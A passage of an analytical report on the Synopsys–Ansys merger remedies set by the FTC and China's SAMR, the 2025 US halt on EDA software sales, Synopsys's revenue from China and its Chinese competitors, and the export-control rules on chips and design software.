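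The FTC announced its settlement on 28 May, the day of the Synopsys earnings call. The commissioners voted 3–0 to accept it and later made the order final by the same vote. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) noted that the settlement was the first merger remedy accepted under the new Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Gets Conditional FTC Green Light on $34 Billion Deal* (2025) reported that the deal still needed only China's approval. On 29 May, another US agency cut Synopsys off from its Chinese customers.

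### SAMR's conditions

China's rules did not automatically require Synopsys to ask for that approval because the companies' revenue was below the threshold for notifying a merger, probably because Ansys earned only about 4% of its revenue in China and Hong Kong. But a 2022 amendment to China's antitrust law lets SAMR call in smaller deals for review if they may harm competition. SAMR notified Synopsys on 14 May 2024 that it would call in the Ansys deal, according to O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024). SAMR also used this power on other technology deals, including Keysight's purchase of the testing company Spirent.

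SAMR approved the takeover on 14 July 2025. Its decision is set out most fully in Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, a briefing from a British law firm. SAMR found possible harm in optical software, photonics software, certain EDA software and design IP, with combined market shares of up to 70–75%. It attached eight conditions, one of which is confidential. The other seven are:

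1. Synopsys must sell its whole optical and photonic simulation business.
2. Ansys must sell its power analysis software business.
3. The companies must honour all existing customer contracts and keep supplying EDA products to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
4. They must not tie or bundle the relevant products of the two companies in any way.
5. They must go on supporting the industry-standard file formats that their EDA products already support.
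6. They must keep existing interoperability agreements for the relevant products, and renew them on request.
7. They must sign interoperability agreements with other EDA vendors.

The first two conditions match the European, British and American remedies. The rest govern how the company behaves and last for at least ten years, until July 2035 or later. Conditions 4 to 7 address the danger that the CMA had considered and dismissed. The two regulators may both have been right about their own markets, since the CMA's reasoning relied on large customers being able to threaten to take their business elsewhere, and a small Chinese design company has less bargaining power. The last condition could also help Chinese EDA vendors, because a newcomer that offers a tool for one step needs to exchange data with the Synopsys tools used before and after that step.

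The third condition is the hardest to reconcile with US law. If BIS sent another letter like the one of 29 May, Synopsys would have to stop deliveries it had promised SAMR it would continue. Schnitger Corporation's *China finally grants approval for Synopsys+Ansys* (2025) expected the promise to be read as subject to American and Chinese law, which would excuse the company. But SAMR could still open an investigation. According to Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025), it opened one against Nvidia in December 2024 over alleged breaches of the conditions on Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which also included fair and non-discriminatory supply to China. The Ansys approval therefore gave China a possible way to retaliate against Synopsys if the United States halts its sales again.

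Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025. The FTC's proposed order gave the two companies ten days from then to hand over the divested businesses, but the sales needed further regulatory approvals, which Synopsys (2025) announced on 10 October. Keysight took over both businesses a week later, and the CMA closed its case in November (CMA, *Synopsys / Ansys merger inquiry*, 2024).

### Did China hold up the deal because of the halt?

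The Financial Times reported on 13 June that SAMR had postponed its approval. It cited two unnamed sources, according to Design & Reuse's *Chinese regulator holds off on clearing $35B Synopsys-Ansys merger* (2025). One said the American halt had complicated the approval, and the other said the review had been delayed from its original 180-day schedule. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Stalls $35B Synopsys-Ansys Merger amid Tightened U.S. EDA Curbs* (2025) and Wang, writing for DIGITIMES Asia, repeated the story, but both relied on the Financial Times, so the claim that the halt caused the delay comes from one unnamed source.

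MLex, a regulatory news service, had published its own information two weeks earlier, on 30 May. Its article *Synopsys, Ansys deal review clock suspended in China* (2025) reported that SAMR had suspended the time limit on its review "at least a week ago", during the last of three phases. Chinese law lets SAMR do this, and the suspended time does not count towards the deadline.

| Date in 2025 | Halt on EDA sales | Ansys review |
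|---|---|---|
| By about 23 May | | SAMR stops the clock |
| 23 May | BIS informs Cadence and Siemens | |
| 28 May | Press reports of the letters | FTC announces its settlement |
| 29 May | BIS informs Synopsys | |
| 13 June | Still in force after the London talks | Financial Times reports a delay |
| 2 July | BIS withdraws the letters | |
| 14 July | | SAMR approves |
| 17 July | | Synopsys completes the purchase |

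If MLex was right, SAMR stopped the clock no later than the day of the first letters, several days before the public or Synopsys knew of them. The halt on sales is therefore very unlikely to be why SAMR stopped the clock. SAMR may have been reacting to earlier American measures, such as the April restriction on Nvidia, or it may have needed time to negotiate conditions. It stopped the clock in all three mergers it conditionally approved that summer, one of which had no American party.

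The halt could still have kept the review clock stopped for longer. SAMR approved the deal 12 days after BIS withdrew the letters, and Trivium China's *China approves Synopsys-Ansys deal, signaling easing of US-China tensions* (2025) took the approval as a sign of better relations. In the other two mergers, SAMR restarted the clock six days before it approved the American company Bunge's purchase of the grain trader Viterra, and 11 days before it approved a merger of two Japanese cargo airlines. A similar interval for Synopsys would mean that the clock restarted between 3 and 8 July, just after the withdrawal. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but these dates fit what the first source told the Financial Times.

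SAMR was also becoming more active in general. It had issued no conditional approvals or prohibitions in the first five months of 2025, according to *2025*, an article on Chinese merger control by the lawyer Emch. On 12 June, while the halt was still in force, it approved Bunge's purchase, so it was not blocking every American deal in retaliation. The Synopsys approval might have come in July anyway.

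Any delay the halt caused was probably short. The Financial Times had reported that SAMR was expected to decide by the end of June, and it decided two weeks later, after a review of just over a year. China could have made Synopsys wait much longer. The merger agreement ran until 15 January 2026, and SAMR could have put the purchase at risk by leaving the review clock stopped until then.

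## Synopsys's China business, its Chinese rivals and whether the controls work

Synopsys's revenue from China fell by almost a fifth in fiscal 2025, the year of the halt. Most of the fall came before BIS sent its letters, so the halt can explain only part of it.

### Revenue from China

| Fiscal year (ends 31 October) | Revenue from China | Share of total | Includes Ansys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $855.0 million | 16.1% | No |
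| 2024 | $989.5 million | 16.1% | No |
| 2025 | $814.3 million | 11.5% | From 17 July 2025 |
| 2026, first nine months | $707.0 million | 9.9% | Yes |

The annual figures come from Synopsys's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Disclosure*, and the latest figures come from its filing for the quarter to July 2026. Full-year results are due on 8 December 2026, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Synopsys za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026*. Synopsys assigns revenue to the country where the licences are located, so its China figure includes sales to an American company's design team in Shanghai but not to a Chinese company's team in Singapore.

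Ansys lowered the Chinese share because it sold little in China. Ansys contributed 10.7% of fiscal 2025 revenue, according to edgar.tools' *Revenue*. Without it, the Chinese share that year would have been at most 12.9%, well below 16.1%.

OpenCapital's *China — Total Revenue* gives quarterly figures. In the six months to April 2025, before the halt, Synopsys took in $331 million from China, 28% less than a year earlier. That drop accounts for three-quarters of the full-year decline. In the next quarter, which included the halt, Chinese revenue rose 57% to $247 million.

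The halt could still have hurt Synopsys despite the jump. Synopsys spreads the revenue from most EDA licences over two to three years, so an order lost in June 2025 would reduce revenue gradually. It records most revenue from design IP and emulators at once, and TrendForce reported that it had resumed some sales of IP and hardware in China while its main EDA tools were still blocked.

Synopsys's revenue in China rose 22% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, but Ansys probably supplied most of the increase. Synopsys (2025) expected $2.9 billion from Ansys in the full year. Before the merger, about 4% of Ansys's revenue came from China. If that share has held, Ansys added close to $90 million in nine months, or about two-thirds of the rise. Even with Ansys, Synopsys's revenue in China was below the $730 million it reported for the same months of fiscal 2024, before the merger.

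### The September 2025 results

Synopsys (2025) reported on 9 September that revenue for the quarter to July had grown 14% to $1.74 billion. Asianet Newsable reported that analysts had expected about $1.77 billion and that the shares fell 19% that evening. They closed about 36% lower the next day.

Investors would not normally react that way to a 2% shortfall in revenue. They were responding to an 8% fall in design IP revenue, to $428 million, and to a much lower profit forecast. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that weak IP sales had forced Synopsys to cut its forecast of full-year earnings from at least $15.11 a share. The new range was $12.76 to $12.80. But the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the new one included Ansys, and Synopsys had borrowed heavily and issued nearly 30 million shares to buy it.

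On the earnings call, published in Intrinsic Alpha's *Earnings Call Transcript*, Ghazi gave three reasons for the IP shortfall:

- **China.** The export restrictions had disrupted "design starts", the launch of new chip projects, in a market that was already weak. Customers asked whether they could finish a chip they began with Synopsys's products, and hesitated to sign for several years. Ghazi said this caution had outlasted the restrictions.
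- **A foundry customer.** Synopsys had spent heavily on IP for a large foundry, which Ghazi did not name, and the sales it expected in 2025 did not materialise.
- **Its own choices.** Synopsys had put engineers on IP for edge AI (AI that runs on devices such as phones), which delayed some of its products for data centres.

Ghazi gave no dollar figure for any of these when he presented them, but he said China and the foundry were the two main causes of the lost revenue. Morgan Stanley analyst Lee Simpson estimated the total IP shortfall at about $120 million. Ghazi did not confirm that number or break it down in his reply.

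The Chinese explanation is plausible, since a customer who postpones a chip also postpones buying the IP for it. But Simpson said he had not seen the same weakness elsewhere in the industry, and Cadence had been under similar restrictions for longer. That suggests the foundry and Synopsys's own decisions mattered a good deal. Ghazi said he had travelled to China six times that quarter to get the Ansys deal approved, and that the company had missed warning signs in its forecast.

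Shareholders have since sued, alleging that Synopsys misled them about the IP business. In a filing, Synopsys calls the claims meritless. It repeats that the 2025 restrictions hurt its business in China, including design IP, but still doesn't say by how much. It also warns that the restrictions may continue to affect design starts there. Total IP revenue was growing again by then, up 11% from a weak quarter a year earlier.

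### What Chinese suppliers can replace

Investors expected Chinese vendors to gain from the halt. The vendors' shares rose when news of the letters broke, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump*. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* noted that by December 2025 Synopsys's management was telling investors that some business in China was moving to local alternatives.

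Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, is strongest in tools for display panels and for analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves. It claimed in the prospectus for its 2022 share listing that its circuit simulator worked for 5-nanometre processes but that most of its other analogue tools worked only down to 28 nanometres. Primarius specialises in mathematical models of transistors and in circuit simulation, while Semitronix helps foundries find out why chips fail.

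These are useful products, but an AI accelerator consists mostly of digital logic. Its designers need software that handles synthesis, placement and routing, and timing checks for an advanced manufacturing process. A Chinese company could use Empyrean's simulator for the few analogue parts of such a chip and still depend on American software for most of the design work.

Huawei made a broader claim in March 2023, when its executive Eric Xu said that Huawei and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, and would finish testing them that year. Huawei's 7-nanometre Kirin 9000S appeared five months later, so either the tools had advanced further than Xu said or Huawei was still using foreign software for its best chips.

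Empyrean is also still small. It reported revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) for 2024, nearly all from China, where Synopsys earned roughly six times as much in fiscal 2024. In its prospectus, Empyrean estimated that it had about 6% of the Chinese EDA market in 2020, while Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than three-quarters. Chinese vendors have probably gained market share since then.

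Chinese vendors may have their best chance at SMIC. TSMC has little reason to write its newest PDKs for Empyrean, whereas SMIC shares Empyrean's interest in a design process that doesn't depend on American suppliers. SMIC's most advanced process also changes less often than TSMC's, which gives the software time to catch up. So restrictions that keep Chinese designers away from TSMC may also help Chinese EDA companies gain customers, because more designers would use SMIC.

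### Do the controls slow Chinese AI chips?

Controls on design software can slow Chinese AI chip development only if Chinese designers lack good substitutes. Trivium China thought they did in 2025, when it wrote that Chinese chip design depended heavily on EDA tools.

The way Synopsys issues licences supports that view. Its contracts last two to three and a half years, but customers receive a new licence key each year, according to the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, cited by TrendForce. If a ban stopped Synopsys from issuing keys, customers would lose the software when their current key expired, not at the end of the contract. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9% of customers would lose access during a 34-day halt, and all of them would during a 12-month ban.

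No one has observed such a ban, however. The best evidence that even a short ban slows chip design is Ghazi's account that customers were afraid to start chips they might not be able to finish. His account makes sense, but he was explaining a bad quarter and had an interest in blaming the government. He also did not say how many of the postponed projects were AI chips rather than, say, chips for cars or household appliances.

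Synopsys makes the opposing argument when it warns investors that trade restrictions may lead customers to replace its products or develop their own. Even the threat of restrictions can have this effect. A Chinese design company whose supplier has cut it off once has a reason to pay for a second set of tools from a Chinese vendor, even if they are worse, and each paying customer helps that vendor improve them.

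But China wanted its own EDA industry before the halt. The same filing describes national policies that favour Chinese companies and government-backed funds that invest in independent EDA. Synopsys's Chinese revenue had also been falling for months before the letters, when almost all its customers could still buy its software. The halt probably added to the demand for Chinese tools, especially among private companies that had been content with American ones, but Chinese vendors would have had state support even without it.

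Ghazi had noticed the same caution among chip companies some years earlier, when he was Synopsys's chief operating officer. Nellis, a Reuters reporter, quoted him on the effects of chip shortages and US export controls: "Every CEO was looking for an alternative." He meant alternative manufacturers, not EDA suppliers. Their worry was good for Synopsys's business, because the company was launching a tool that made it easier to move an analogue design from one foundry to another.

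A related objection is that lost Chinese sales leave American companies with less money for research. China accounted for 9.9% of Synopsys's revenue in the nine months to July 2026. If the company had lost all of that revenue and cut research and development in proportion, it would have spent about $210 million less of its $2.1 billion research budget. This would have been a real loss, but Synopsys would still have spent many times Empyrean's entire revenue on research.

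The halt itself has not visibly reduced Synopsys's research spending, which rose 23% in those nine months, although most of the increase came from adding Ansys's staff. In September 2025 Synopsys announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, and it later attributed part of a saving in research costs to the layoffs. The weak IP business was one reason for the cuts, so lost Chinese sales may have indirectly reduced Synopsys's research, but the company has not said by how much.

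Others might answer that both sides overrate the software. Huawei's history supports that view, since losing TSMC set back its phone chips much more than losing software updates had. A company can keep using an old or illegal copy of a program, but it has no similar way to replace a foundry.

Design software still matters, because a foundry can't make a chip without a finished layout. Old tools also become less useful when a designer moves to a new process. But few Chinese AI companies can legally use the newest foreign processes for their accelerators. For a team designing for SMIC at 7 nanometres, software from a few years ago may be good enough. Software controls would matter more if SMIC advanced quickly, or if Chinese designers regained access to TSMC's best processes.

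### The rules since July 2025

On 10 October 2025, three months after the halt ended, President Trump said that the United States would control exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He was responding to wider Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and the May halt had also been a response to Chinese controls on minerals. He didn't define "critical software", but EDA tools were an obvious candidate. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October, and the threatened controls did not take effect.

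The narrower rules still apply. They include the Entity List, the 2022 control on gate-all-around software and, according to Synopsys, controls on software for advanced packages that combine several chips, such as those in AI accelerators.

The latest major rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concentrates on computing power and foundries. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for rating chips. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which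 date from 2022, would reach it.

The new rule's section on foundries affects chip designers more directly. Under an existing rule, a foundry must presume that certain advanced logic chips are meant for data centres, and so need a licence, unless it can show otherwise. The new rule, which follows the dispute over TSMC's chip for Sophgo, removes some of the ways to show this when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country, such as China, for which advanced AI chips need a licence.

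BIS's summary of the rule lists no new control on EDA software. Leaving the software out fits the view that controls on foundries are more effective at stopping chips, though it may also reflect the trouble the 2025 halt caused. The rules could still change, and when Synopsys (2026) published its financial targets in August, it said they assumed no further changes to export controls.

### A Chinese version of the AI tools

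Synopsys is trying to sell more advanced products in China. Ravi Subramanian, its chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia that the company had begun to explore partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview from 9 October. Synopsys wants to offer Chinese customers design tools similar to GPT-Synopsys, the model it is building with OpenAI. Subramanian said chip companies now need to complete a design in under a year and work on more designs at once. The report names no Chinese partner.

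Synopsys probably needs a Chinese AI partner because OpenAI does not offer its services in China. A Chinese model that operates Synopsys's tools could make customers more dependent on them. But the partner would also learn how an AI system can design a chip, and it could apply some of that knowledge to tools from Empyrean or Huawei. BIS could still block Synopsys's part of such a product with another letter like the one it sent in May 2025.
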